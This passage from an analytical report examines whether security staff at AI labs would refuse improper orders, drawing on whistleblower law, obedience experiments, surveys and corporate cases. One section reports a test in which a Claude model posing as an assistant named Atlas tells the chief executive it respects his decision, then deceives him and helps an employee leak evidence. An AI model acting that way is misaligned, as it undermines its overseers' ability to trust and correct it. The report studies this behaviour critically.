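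Section 1102.5 doesn't stop an employer from acting against staff whose reports violate the confidentiality of trade secrets, and almost everything that security staff handle at a lab is a trade secret. But the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected breach of law. An engineer could therefore show an access log to a prosecutor, but not to a journalist.

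Employees with a good retaliation claim can still lose. Wallen Lawson, who sold paint for the manufacturer PPG, said his supervisor told him to tint slow-selling paint to colours nobody had ordered, so that the shop would have to sell it at a discount instead of returning it. Lawson refused and complained twice to the company's ethics hotline. His complaints eventually led PPG to stop the practice, but it left the supervisor in charge of him and fired him in 2017. Kruger (2022), in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc*, set out a test that favours employees. Once they show that retaliation contributed to the dismissal, the employer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired them anyway. According to Bloomberg Law's *PPG Wins Retaliation Suit Despite Worker-Friendly Proof Standard* (2022), a federal judge found in November 2022 that PPG had met this standard,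 because Lawson had missed sales goals and scored badly on store visits before he reported anything.

A remedy this slow and uncertain only slightly reduces $C$, the cost of refusing in the earlier formula. Suppose that refusing costs an engineer $1 million in pay and shares, and that a lawsuit has a 40% chance of recovering all of it after five years. At an interest rate of 5%, that chance is worth

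$$\frac{0.4 \times 1{,}000{,}000}{1.05^5} \approx 313{,}000$$

dollars today, so refusing still costs the engineer about $687,000. Section 1102.5 adds a civil penalty, payable to the employee, of at most $10,000 per violation.

### What SB 53 adds

In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, a law specifically for frontier labs (full text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* found, from public information, that only OpenAI had the heavier duties. Other companies have probably become subject to them since, as models and revenues have grown.

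The law's new whistleblower rights belong to "covered employees", who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". One such incident is unauthorized access to a model's weights that leads to death, injury or loss of property. The Institute for Law & AI points out that anybody in information security is in some sense responsible for that risk, but a court could read the phrase narrowly to include only a lab's safety team. On the broad reading, information security and insider risk staff have a strong claim to coverage, data center guards a weaker one, and bodyguards hardly any.

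Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 covers independent contractors. A guard employed by an outside security firm may have more protection, because section 1102.5 also counts some companies that use another firm's workers as employers.

Covered employees may report a violation of SB 53's transparency rules or "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk. The second ground is new because it doesn't require anybody to have broken a law. But the definition of a catastrophic risk is narrow. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, and it must happen in one of three ways: the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. The Institute for Law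 & AI notes that a cyberattack which a person directs a model to carry out doesn't count, however large. The definition therefore leaves out much of the danger that Forethought describes, and staff who saw a leader using AI to take power would have to argue that this broke some other law.

They may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee who can investigate. The law doesn't expressly protect going to the press. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. These developers must share reports with officers and directors every quarter, except any who are accused in the report. But nothing explicitly bars a company from trying to find out who made an anonymous report. The insider risk team has the best tools for that, so its members may have to decide whether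 to unmask a colleague.

SB 53 offers one quick remedy. A court can grant a temporary injunction if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company retaliated, and the company can't suspend the injunction by appealing. That might get an employee back to work in weeks.

None of these whistleblower provisions covers refusing an order, but another part of the law may do so indirectly. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it protects unreleased weights from people inside the company as well as outside it. Breaking that framework violates a state statute, unlike breaking Nejadian's guidelines, so section 1102.5 should protect an engineer who refuses to help. This argument combines two statutes, and a court might not accept it. It also depends on what the lab promised in its framework, which leadership can write vaguely or change, provided it publishes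 the new version with a justification within 30 days.

### New York, Illinois, Europe and Congress

Some places protect employees who refuse orders more than California does. California's rules differ from some comparable ones mainly in how they treat mistakes about the law and conduct that is dangerous but legal.

| Law | Reporting a suspected breach | Reporting a lawful danger | Refusing to take part |
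|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Reasonable belief is enough | Not covered | Only if the act would really break the law |
| California, SB 53 | Reasonable belief is enough, for breaches of SB 53 | Catastrophic risks only, for covered employees | Not covered |
| New York, Labor Law section 740 | Reasonable belief is enough | Substantial and specific dangers to the public | Covered for suspected breaches and for such dangers |
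| Illinois, Whistleblower Act | Good-faith belief is enough | Substantial and specific dangers | Good-faith belief in a breach is enough |
| EU whistleblower directive | Reasonable belief is enough, in listed fields of EU law | Mostly not covered | Not covered |

New York also protects contractors. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of violations of the Act. The directive and section 1102.5 both cover relatives who might suffer retaliation, but SB 53's own provisions don't. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this gap could discourage whistleblowers in the Bay Area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI.

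Congress has not passed an equivalent. Senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in May 2025 and sent it to committee, but Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) did not list it as enacted on 3 August 2026. The bill would suit security staff well because it would protect employees and independent contractors who report AI security vulnerabilities to regulators, the Justice Department or Congress, according to a summary in PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. But Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill could leave out people who report violations of state AI law. An engineer who told federal officials about a breach of SB 53 might therefore still have to rely on California law.

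### Soldiers, employees and reckless orders

Unlike a security employee, a soldier who disobeys a lawful order commits an offence under US military law. Soldiers who obey an unlawful order have a defence, unless they knew it was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense would have known. They must therefore refuse an order to shoot prisoners, for example. A court-martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering villagers at My Lai although he said he was following orders.

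The law usually lets a private employee refuse an order but doesn't require it. No one can prosecute an engineer for disobeying the chief executive or for resigning, and the law generally doesn't require the engineer to report what the company is doing. But an employee who commits a crime on instructions is still guilty of it, and prosecutors may look at security staff in particular, as Joe Sullivan's conviction over his conduct at Uber shows. Section 2802 of the Labor Code, in an older text on Justia, makes the employer pay for losses that an employee suffers by obeying orders, even unlawful ones, unless the employee believed at the time that they were unlawful. An engineer who asks whether an order is legal, hears that it probably isn't and obeys anyway may therefore lose this protection, which an engineer who never asked would keep.

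In both systems, protection for refusing an order depends on whether the order is unlawful, so neither helps much with an order that is lawful but reckless. A soldier has to obey such an order, while an engineer may refuse it but in California can then be fired. SB 53 would fully protect a covered employee who reported a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, but the company could still fire them the next day for refusing to help create that danger. The company would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the employee for not doing their work even without the report, and a written refusal would help it prove that.

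One reason to leave this gap is that courts can decide more easily whether an act breaks a statute than whether a launch is too risky. Another is that companies couldn't work if each employee could veto every risk. Nejadian's managers had a decent motive, which was to let people who had lost their homes rebuild. But there is little law on AI, and it is new, so an order could be extremely dangerous without breaking any rule. New York's approach seems a reasonable compromise because it protects refusal only when the employee reasonably believes there is a substantial and specific danger to the public.

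### When the board and the chief executive disagree

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, and Delaware law puts the board in charge. If the board and the chief executive give conflicting lawful instructions, the board's take precedence. If the board votes to dismiss a chief executive who has a contract, the chief executive may be owed money but can't stay in office by calling the vote invalid.

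The board, however, can act only by voting at a proper meeting or by unanimous written consent. A director acting alone has no special authority over an engineer. An engineer who gets conflicting orders by phone from a director and the chief executive should therefore not lock either of them out because of a call alone. The sensible course is to ask the company's lawyers for the signed resolution, keep the logs, and delay any unusual transfers of weights in the meantime.

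The lawyers may also disagree or take sides. Delaware's Court of Chancery can then hear a fast-track case to decide who holds the office, though this may still take weeks or months. Meanwhile, it can order both sides to leave things as they are. A chief executive who controls most of the votes can often replace the directors, and the new board's decision then counts.

### Three invented orders

Suppose a chief executive tells an engineer to copy an unreleased model's weights to the executive's private server. If the lab is a large developer and its framework says such weights stay on company systems, the engineer can refuse on the ground that the copy would violate SB 53. Without that promise, the engineer's right to refuse is less clear. Taking a company's trade secrets for somebody else's benefit is a federal crime, but the chief executive will say he needs the copy for work, and the engineer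 can't easily prove otherwise. The engineer would be safer reporting the order to the company's lawyers or a superior and waiting for their answer before copying anything. If the company fires the engineer for the report, an injunction might restore the job within weeks, while damages would probably take years.

An order to launch a model despite a failed security review is harder to refuse. The review is normally a matter of company policy, like Nejadian's guidelines, so leadership may overrule it. The engineer can refuse to write that the model passed, since SB 53 forbids a large developer to make materially false statements about its compliance with its framework. They can refuse to help with the launch if the framework made passing the review a condition, and they can report the launch if it poses a catastrophic risk. But if the review found a flaw that might expose thousands of customers'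 conversations, and no privacy law or regulatory order like the one that bound Twitter forbids the launch, the company can fire an engineer in California who won't help, and the engineer has no legal remedy.

Finally, a board might lawfully appoint a new chief executive, only for the old one to tell the guards to keep her out of the building. They may refuse, because he no longer speaks for their employer and can't fire them. Whistleblower law may not help them much, as shutting somebody out of an office doesn't necessarily break a statute. The board's authority protects them only as far as they have evidence of it, so they need to see the resolution or hear from the company's lawyers. If the guards work for an outside firm, the old chief executive might persuade it to send them elsewhere and supply more obliging ones. The new chief executive could ask the Court of Chancery for an interim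 order, which would perhaps come within days. Until then, her predecessor would still be inside, with whatever access the information security staff had left him.

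## Experiments and surveys on obedience and refusal

The law affects what people risk by refusing, but they sometimes obey even when they risk nothing. The psychologist Stanley Milgram found this at Yale University in 1961 and 1962, when he asked volunteers to give a stranger electric shocks. They could leave at any time and keep their pay, but in the best-known version most continued to the strongest shock. Some of his 23 versions resemble situations that security staff might face, such as a boss who gives orders by phone, colleagues who refuse, or two bosses who disagree.

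### Milgram's experiments

Milgram's *The Perils of Obedience* describes an experiment in which a volunteer, the "teacher", read out word pairs to a "learner" in the next room. After each wrong answer, the teacher was to press the next of 30 switches, labelled from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an actor who received no shocks. He grunted at 75 volts, demanded his release at 150, screamed at 285 and soon afterwards fell silent. Whenever the teacher hesitated, the experimenter told him to continue. Of the first 40 men, 25 continued to 450 volts.

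Milgram pointed out that the experimenter couldn't take away the volunteers' income or offer them a reward. A chief executive can do both, so the experiments may understate obedience at work. They may also overstate it, because the volunteers had less than an hour to make sense of a strange situation, while an engineer may have known the company for years.

*Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 versions of Milgram's obedience experiment and checked the counts against his handwritten data sheets. Of 740 participants, 323 (44%) went to 450 volts, but the rate varied greatly between versions.

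| Version | Reached 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Experimenter in the room, learner audible next door | 25 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves and is available only by phone | 9 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 |
| Two experimenters give opposite orders | 4 of 20 |
| Two fellow teachers refuse | 4 of 40 |
| Two fellow teachers urge the volunteer on | 29 of 40 |
| Volunteer reads out the words, somebody else presses the switch | 37 of 40 |
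| Volunteer chooses the strength of the shocks | 1 of 40 |

When somebody else pressed the switch, nearly all the volunteers kept reading out the words to the end. Security work is often like this, since an engineer may only approve an executive's request for access, and someone else would do any harm that followed. Volunteers also obeyed more when they were further from the learner. Only 16 of 40 went to the end when he was in the same room, and 12 of 40 when they had to hold his hand on a metal plate. A leader who misused a model would probably harm strangers whom the engineer never meets.

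Volunteers in Milgram's experiments at Yale rarely gave strong shocks without explicit orders. Haslam and colleagues found eight factors that independently predicted obedience, and the strongest was whether the experimenter told volunteers to increase the shocks or let them choose the level. This suggests that a chief executive who wants something improper may have to ask for it plainly, which creates a witness and perhaps a written record. But employees' careers can depend on guessing what the boss wants, so hints probably work better in a company than they did in the experiments.

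Volunteers in Milgram's experiments obeyed orders given by phone much less often than orders given in person. His 1974 book, *Obedience to Authority*, adds that some gave weaker shocks than ordered but assured the experimenter by phone that they were following instructions. Staff who work remotely could likewise carry out an order slowly or badly without arguing about it.

The disagreement between the two experimenters stopped most people, though accounts differ on how many. Milgram wrote that nobody gave another shock once the experimenters disagreed, and Scientific American lists this version among those in which nobody reached 450 volts. Haslam and colleagues took their figure of 4 in 20 from a second part of the same version, because the first part ended at 150 volts.

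In the laboratory experiments, however, stopping was also the harmless choice. If a chief executive orders an engineer to copy the model weights and the board forbids it, the engineer protects the weights by doing nothing. But in a dispute over who runs the company, doing nothing helps whoever already has access.

### When colleagues refuse

Milgram (1965), in *Liberating Effects of Group Pressure*, describes the version with rebellious peers. Two actors posing as fellow teachers sat beside the volunteer. One left the machine after the 150-volt shock and the other after 210 volts, and the experimenter then told the volunteer to carry on alone. Of 40 volunteers, 36 defied him, compared with 14 of 40 in a group without the actors. No other variation Milgram had tried undermined the experimenter as effectively.

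The second refusal seems to have had a larger effect than the first. Between the two actors' departures, 12 volunteers stopped, compared with 7 over the same stretch in the other group. Another 12 stopped immediately after the second actor left, compared with none at that point in the other group.

Jerry Burger's partial replication of Milgram's experiment, published in 2009, also suggests that one person's refusal may not be enough to make others refuse. To spare participants most of the distress, Burger ended each session once it was clear whether the participant would go beyond 150 volts. He chose that point because 79% of the people who passed it in Milgram's comparable version had gone on to the end. Of 40 people, 28 (70%) were willing to continue, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's version, a difference that could easily be chance. Another 30 people first watched an actor refuse at 90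 volts, and 19 of them (63%) were still willing to continue. The actor quit before the learner had demanded to be released, so the refusal may have looked oversensitive. Burger also screened out anyone who seemed likely to find the experiment too stressful, which may have affected his results.

In the earlier model of guards who watch each other, refusals spread because each one makes the leader's plan look more likely to fail. Milgram's volunteers had no such plan to consider, so refusals must also spread in other ways. Milgram suggests that the actors' refusals gave volunteers the idea of refusing, showed them that nothing bad happened to those who refused, and confirmed their suspicion that the shocks were wrong. Most of the volunteers didn't notice this influence. Of the 36 who defied the experimenter, 27 said they would have stopped anyway, which is hard to believe because only 14 of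 40 stopped when no actors refused.

Peer pressure to obey had very little effect. When the two actors obeyed and told the volunteer that he couldn't quit, 29 of 40 volunteers went to the end, three more than without the actors. If this holds in companies, a leader gains little by surrounding an engineer who has doubts with obedient colleagues, but risks a lot by giving an improper order to a whole team at once.

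### Did the volunteers believe it?

Gina Perry, who co-wrote *Meta-Milgram*, found from recordings in Milgram's archive at Yale that the experimenter often went beyond the four standard phrases Milgram had published for urging participants on. Many participants also seem to have doubted that the shocks were real. In *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (2020), Perry and three colleagues reported that in 18 of the 23 versions of the experiment, participants who fully believed in the shocks gave weaker ones on average than those who didn't.

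Participants who believed the shocks were real may therefore have disobeyed more often than the headline figures imply. But participants described their beliefs afterwards, when those who had obeyed had good reason to say they had seen through the experiment. One woman trembled throughout, kept asking whether she had to go on, and squealed in disbelief when she found out the learner was an actor, but months later she wrote that she hadn't believed the shocks were real.

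This criticism probably weakens the comparisons between versions less than it weakens the rates, although some versions may have been harder to believe than others. For example, volunteers might well have suspected that two experimenters quarrelling in front of them were acting. Volunteers' doubt about the harm also makes the experiments more relevant in one respect, because security staff can rarely be sure that an order is harmful. An employee who thinks "there is probably a good reason for this" can comply with a fairly clear conscience.

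Others accept that people obeyed but disagree about why. Milgram thought obedient people come to see themselves as instruments of somebody else's wishes and stop feeling responsible for what they do. The psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam (not the Haslam of *Meta-Milgram*) think the volunteers carried on because they believed in the cause and identified with the experimenter and his science more than with the learner. With Joanne Smith, they asked social psychologists and students to judge how strongly people in 15 versions of the experiment would identify with each side, and these ratings correlated with actual obedience. The students' ratings are the better evidence, because the social psychologists may have already known Milgram's results.

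People's responses to the experimenter's phrases also seem to support them. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority* reports that Burger and two colleagues later found that people complied less as the phrases became more forceful. An appeal to the needs of the experiment worked better than "You have no other choice". However, the experimenter used the forceful phrases only on people who had already resisted the gentler ones, so the forceful phrases would probably have failed more often anyway.

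If Reicher and Haslam are right, a leader at an AI lab who wanted staff to do something improper would do best to appeal to the company's mission rather than command them. The leader might say, for example, that the company has to move before a less careful competitor does. Staff who joined because they believed in the mission would be the most receptive, but they might also be the first to refuse an order that plainly betrayed it. Under Milgram's own theory, what staff think of the mission should matter much less.

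### Two hospitals, two results

Charles Hofling and colleagues tested obedience at work in *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships* (1966). An unknown man phoned nurses on duty, said he was a doctor, and told each one to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten, twice the maximum dose on the label. Hospital rules didn't allow orders by phone, and the drug wasn't on the ward's approved list. Of the 22 nurses, 21 set out to give it. The drug was a harmless placebo, and a researcher stepped in before any patient received it.

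Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson got almost the opposite result in *Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders* (1977). Their caller ordered about three times the usual dose of Valium and used the name of a doctor the nurses knew. Only 2 of 18 nurses were ready to give it.

Rank and Jacobson had deliberately changed the experiment so that the nurses knew the drug and could talk to colleagues. Astroten was an invented drug, so a nurse had only the label to weigh against a doctor's word and could suppose that he knew something she didn't. With Valium, she could tell from her training that the dose was wrong. A nurse who feels uneasy alone may decide that she has misunderstood, but if a colleague is uneasy too, they have a reason to ring the doctor back or ask the pharmacy.

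Rank and Jacobson made both changes at once, so the two studies can't show which mattered more. Nurses may also have become more willing to question doctors in the eleven years between the studies. Still, the difference between 95% and 11% is too large to be due to chance, even with 40 nurses in all. The second group also refused even though the caller claimed to be someone they knew, which should have made them more trusting.

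One of Milgram's participants, who worked part-time as a nurse, shows how specific this kind of training can be. She went to 450 volts. Afterwards she explained that in the hospital she could query a doubtful dose three times and then take it to a supervisor. There she knew what rights she had, she said, but in the laboratory she didn't. (In six years she had questioned a dose about once.)

Security engineers at a lab are in some ways like the nurses with Valium. They know what it means to copy model weights to a private server, and their profession trains them to distrust urgent phone calls from important people. A data center guard who is told to let a crate of equipment through is closer to the nurses with Astroten. An engineer can also be in that position if the order concerns a secret project. Restrictions on who may discuss a project, like OpenAI's "information tenting", take away the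 knowledge and the colleagues that seem to have helped Rank and Jacobson's nurses. A lab could reduce this problem by naming a few people outside the project, such as a lawyer, whom security staff may always consult.

### What people say they would do

Milgram also described his experiment to 40 people and asked how far they would go. All of them said they would stop before the end. *To defy or not to defy* (Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange, 2012) repeated this comparison of predicted and actual obedience with an order closer to office life.

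The participants were 149 students in Amsterdam. A stern experimenter asked each one for the names of a few fellow students and described a study of sensory deprivation in which people had panicked and hallucinated. He said he wanted to repeat it with students. He told the participant to write an enthusiastic message to the friends they had named, using words such as "exciting" or "superb" and leaving out the dangers. He then left the room, which had a mailbox and forms for telling the university's research committee that the study was unethical. Participants could report him anonymously or not write the message, without penalty in either case.

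Of the 149 participants, 114 (77%) obeyed, 21 (14%) refused and 14 (9%) reported him. Another 138 students only read a description of the situation. Of these, 4% predicted that they themselves would obey, 32% that they would refuse and 64% that they would report him. They thought the average student would be more likely to obey, but still expected only 19% to do so.

Hofling's team had asked nurses and nursing students the same kind of question, so there are three comparisons.

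| Study | Said they would defy the order | Defied it |
|---|---|---|
| Milgram | 40 of 40 (100%) | 14 of 40 (35%) |
| Hofling | 31 of 33 (94%) | 1 of 22 (5%) |
| Bocchiaro and colleagues | 133 of 138 (96%) | 35 of 149 (23%) |

The people in the middle column were never tested, but they were broadly similar to those who were. Their predictions were almost the same in all three studies, although actual defiance ranged from 5% to 35%. Rank and Jacobson's nurses would presumably also have predicted that they would refuse, and most would have been right. So people's predictions seem to be very weak evidence of whether they are in a situation where people refuse.

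Nine of the 14 students who reported the experimenter had also obeyed him and written the message. A security engineer who did the same would give leadership its access, and a regulator might hear about it a week later. The report could be enough to stop a slow plan, but it wouldn't recover model weights that had already been copied.

Bocchiaro and colleagues found no significant differences in personality between students who obeyed, refused or reported. But only 35 people defied the experimenter, so they could easily have missed a real difference, and they say detecting one would take more than 250 participants. A personality test looks like a poor way for a lab to find people who will refuse, though whom it hires may still matter.

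Research on real workplaces finds a larger role for character. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes a survey by Dungan, Young and Waytz of 150 people in many professions. Concern for others and loyalty were the key variables associated with reporting misconduct, while participants wrongly expected features of the organisation to matter much more. These findings may not contradict the experiments, because everyone in Amsterdam faced the same strong pressure, while employees in a survey face very different situations and describe their own motives, perhaps too favourably.

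Obedience rates also vary between studies for reasons nobody fully understands, so no single rate can serve as a forecast for a security department. In a Dutch study from the 1980s, over 90% of participants obeyed orders to make increasingly hostile remarks to someone taking a test. *Defying Unjust Authority* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2010) used a similar procedure, and only 30% obeyed to the end. Behavioral Scientist's *How Would People Behave in Milgram’s Experiment Today?* reports that a 2015 replication by Dariusz Dolinski and colleagues found more obedience than Milgram had, though with weaker shocks.

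### Surveys of soldiers and security professionals

In 2025, researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst polled 818 active-duty members of the US armed forces about unlawful orders. According to UMass Amherst (2025), 80% understood that they have a duty to uphold the constitution, human rights and humanitarian law even if ordered to violate them. About 9% said they would obey any order. The researchers conclude that many service members can tell legal orders from illegal ones (article republished in Minnesota Lawyer, 2025). Some analysts had doubted this because the forces condition troops to obey and don't train them in legal nuances.

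The poll is encouraging about what troops know, and knowledge seems to have mattered to Rank and Jacobson's nurses. It is much weaker evidence of how troops would behave. Charli Carpenter, who directs the laboratory that ran the poll, calls it "a murkier question" whether they would actually disobey, according to UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*. Soldiers answering a survey can picture a clear case, such as an order to shoot civilians, while a real order may come with a plausible excuse and little time to think. Security staff at a lab have no comparable list of famous crimes to recognise, and their job includes nothing like the soldier's legal duty to refuse.

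Some surveys of security professionals have the advantage of asking what people have already done. In 2023, the security company Bitdefender published a survey it had paid for of more than 400 IT and security professionals in the US and Europe. About 42% said that somebody had told them to keep a data breach confidential when they knew they should report it, and about 30% said that they had kept such a breach confidential. If everyone in the second group was also in the first, about 70% of those who received the instruction followed it at least once, which is close to the 77% in Amsterdam. The true share could be lower, because some people might have kept quiet without being told to.

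Bitdefender's 2025 survey covered about 1,200 people in a slightly different set of countries, and 58% said someone had told them to keep a breach quiet. The company sells security products and benefits from alarming findings. Respondents also judged for themselves whether they should have reported the breach, and a lawyer might have disagreed. But people have reason to under-report something that makes them look bad, so the true rate may be higher.

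Splunk, another vendor, surveyed 500 chief information security officers and similar executives for *The CISO Report* (2025). About 21% said that someone had pressured them not to report a compliance problem, which deserves some weight because they were describing their own experience. Another question asked for a prediction, and 59% said they would become whistleblowers if their company ignored compliance requirements. In the Amsterdam study, 64% of the students asked to predict their own behavior said they would report, but only 9% of those in the experiment did.

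Keeping quiet about a breach is also easier than most of what an improper order at a lab would require. It takes no action and the breach has already happened, whereas copying weights or deleting logs requires the employee to act and leaves traces. These surveys therefore probably overstate how many security staff would carry out such an order, but they may be a fair guide to how many would stay silent after seeing a colleague do it.

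No widely known survey has asked security staff at AI labs what they have refused or would refuse to do, although a lab might have run one internally. A useful survey would ask about past instructions rather than hypothetical ones. Even then, staff might not trust a promise of anonymity if their own colleagues could trace their answers.

### An AI model that went around its chief executive

A lab that gives security work to an AI model can test the model directly by putting it in an invented situation and recording what it does. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) describes a test of this kind that Anthropic published in July 2026. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the name Atlas, made it an assistant to a fictional safety team at Anthropic, and let it read the team's messages, diaries and research documents. They told it to be honest and useful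 to its colleagues, and to "do the right thing, even when it's hard".

Atlas found conflicting results in a safety evaluation of a new model the company was about to release. It raised this with the team, then emailed a fictional version of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He replied that he had reviewed the evidence and decided to proceed. Atlas answered that it respected his decision, but then tried to alert outside researchers. When that failed, it gave the evidence to a junior employee called Jenny, encouraged her to raise the concern outside the company, and helped her leak the evidence.

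The order to drop the matter was closer to reckless than unlawful, and the law gives human employees the least protection against reckless orders. Atlas first went to the team and then to senior leadership, as a conscientious employee might. Afterwards it deceived the chief executive about what it was doing. It didn't block the release or take control of anything, but an insider risk team would treat a human who acted the same way as a leaker. Aengus Lynch, the lead researcher, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that this was "clearly an example of AI out of control" even if the motives were ethical, and asked who would be accountable for a leak that nobody had told the model to make.

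The test is weak evidence of how often Claude would do this in a real company. The researchers built the scenario to look like a cover-up, and the instruction to do the right thing may have made defiance more likely. Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, objected that researchers can set up such scenarios to get a particular outcome, and that Anthropic seems to have an incentive to present AI as dangerous. The Bureau's article also doesn't give the number of runs in which Claude leaked. Atlas had no power to grant or refuse access, so the test doesn't show whether Claude would withhold an approval that an executive wanted.

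Still, it is evidence against assuming that an AI model in a security job would do whatever the chief executive says. Leaders would have more influence over such a model than over human staff, because they could change its instructions. A chief executive who wanted compliance could delete the line about doing the right thing and test new versions until one obeyed, but could not rehearse an improper order on a human engineer without revealing the plan. A lab that used copies of one model for all its approvals would also lose most of the benefit of having several approvers, since the copies would tend to make the same decision.

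Anthropic called Claude's conduct "clear misaligned behaviour" that researchers should study and mitigate. There are good reasons to train a model not to deceive its employer or leak documents, but that training could also make it less willing to refuse openly. A model that doesn't leak but still refuses to approve improper requests would be a much better guard than one that neither leaks nor refuses.

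## Cases from corporate security departments

Enough is public about five companies (Twitter, Barclays, eBay, Uber and Arm China) to show roughly what their security staff did when somebody senior gave them a bad instruction. None of these companies trains frontier AI models, but the instructions concerned access to sensitive data, an anonymous critic, a hostile newsletter, a concealed breach and control of an office, and a lab's leaders could give instructions about any of these.

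Outsiders learned of these cases largely by luck. The eBay case came out because the victims noticed people following them and contacted the police. A whistleblower told Barclays' board what its chief executive had done. Uber's new chief executive discovered the truth about an old breach and announced it. At Twitter, outside writers boasted online about their access, which led a regulator to ask questions. Arm China's owners announced their dispute because they had lost control of the company.

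Successful refusals leave much less evidence. If an engineer privately talks an executive out of a request, there is no victim, no investigation and usually no document. Refusals and complaints that get an employee fired can also stay out of public view. Karl Hansen, a former security employee at Tesla, alleged that the company fired him for reporting misconduct to management and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The main issues went to arbitration, which is normally private, and the Supreme Court declined to revive his lawsuit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Justices Skip Ex-Worker Whistleblower Claim Against Tesla, Musk* (2025).

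Quiet compliance is just as hard to count. About 120 people admitted in Bitdefender's 2023 survey that they had kept a breach quiet, and hardly any such cases reach a criminal court.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. In four of the five cases, security staff carried out at least part of an improper plan. Suppose that these five were a fair sample of the cases that become public, and that an obeyed order is $k$ times as likely to become public as a refused one. The true share of improper orders that staff obey would then be

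$$\frac{4}{4+k}$$

This is 80% if $k=1$, 29% if $k=10$ and 94% if $k=1/4$. Nobody knows $k$, and the five cases are not a fair sample because scandals are easier to find. Case evidence is therefore almost useless for estimating how often security staff refuse, but much better for seeing how they come to refuse or obey.

### Twitter: full access for outside writers

When Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, the company was already under an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, to protect its users' data. The FTC had imposed it earlier that year, after Twitter violated a 2011 order.

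FTC chair Lina Khan wrote to the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee that layoffs, dismissals and resignations that autumn had removed many of the people who protected user data, including the chief privacy, information and compliance officers (FTC, 2024). She wrote that nobody was left who was responsible for interpreting and changing the company's data policies to comply with the order.

In early December, Musk reportedly told staff to give an outside writer "full access to everything at Twitter". Staff assigned the writer a company laptop and an internal account, and the plan was to add more privileges than an average employee had. Longtime information security employees then intervened, worried that this would expose users' private information and so violate the FTC's order. In the end, the writers got no direct access to Twitter's systems, and other employees operated the systems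 for them.

The security employees provided a safer substitute rather than openly defying Musk, and he lost little by it. The writers still saw internal messages and published articles about them. One of them said publicly that her team had "extensive, unfiltered access". She may not have known what the security employees had withheld, or may not have cared. The case does not show that the same employees would have blocked something Musk badly wanted and could get in no other way.

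Khan's letter doesn't mention any punishment of the employees who intervened, or what, if anything, they told Musk. According to Khan, Musk's instructions would have violated the FTC's order, and her staff dropped the matter because the employees had prevented the violation. She had a reason to tell the story this way, because the committee was investigating whether her agency had treated Twitter unfairly. The quotation from Musk comes from a Washington Post article. But her account of the employees' intervention is fairly strong evidence, because it rests on the company's answers and on depositions of former employees.

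A regulator's order is an unusually good ground for refusing because it names the company, so nobody can say that it doesn't apply. The FTC's order required controls on access to every database of consumer information and forbade Twitter to misrepresent how much of that information third parties could see. An engineer could therefore point to a particular clause, whereas Patrick Nejadian, the Los Angeles health official, had only guidelines. The FTC also assigns compliance staff to each order, and they read press reports and complaints as well as the company's own filings. An employee who helped to break the order would have had to worry about being questioned later even if the plan succeeded, which raises $P$, the expected penalty after a success in the guard's formula. An engineer can also present the refusal as a favour to the boss, since breaking the order would get the company in trouble.

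Such an order covers only the dangers that the regulator had in mind. Leadership can also try to get rid of it, as Twitter did when it unsuccessfully asked a court to end the FTC's order. A future regulator might agree to end an order or stop checking compliance. With the compliance chiefs gone, Twitter's engineers had to interpret the order themselves, which is easier when the request is as extreme as "no limits".

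The same order seems to have done less to slow Twitter Blue, a paid subscription that Musk wanted to launch quickly. A privacy and security expert who had recently left the company testified that the launch was too fast for a proper security and privacy review. One likely reason is that security staff set up accounts, so they could change what the writers received, but product teams could launch a subscription without their help. Another is that skipping a review is less clearly a breach than giving an outsider a company laptop.

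The departures that autumn also bear on the worry that resignations leave only compliant people behind. Enough employees willing to refuse stayed at Twitter to stop one bad order, and they were not the executives with privacy or compliance in their titles. It isn't clear how long such resistance would have lasted if Musk had kept making similar requests and more of these employees had left.

Most AI labs are not under an order like Twitter's. The nearest equivalent in California is a plain promise about unreleased weights in a lab's SB 53 safety framework. Supervised access would also solve less of the problem at a lab. A colleague at the keyboard can stop an executive from copying the weights. But if the danger is what a helpful-only model would do for the executive, the colleague would have to understand the requests well enough to know which ones to stop.

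### Barclays: a search that stopped and started again

In June 2016, a board member at Barclays, a British bank, received an anonymous letter about a recently hired senior executive. The letter, signed "John Q. Public", raised personal concerns about the executive and questioned the role of Jes Staley, the chief executive, in hiring him. A second letter, apparently from employees, made similar complaints. Staley thought that both letters were malicious and that the first came from outside the bank. On 28 June he asked Group Security to find out who had written the first letter.

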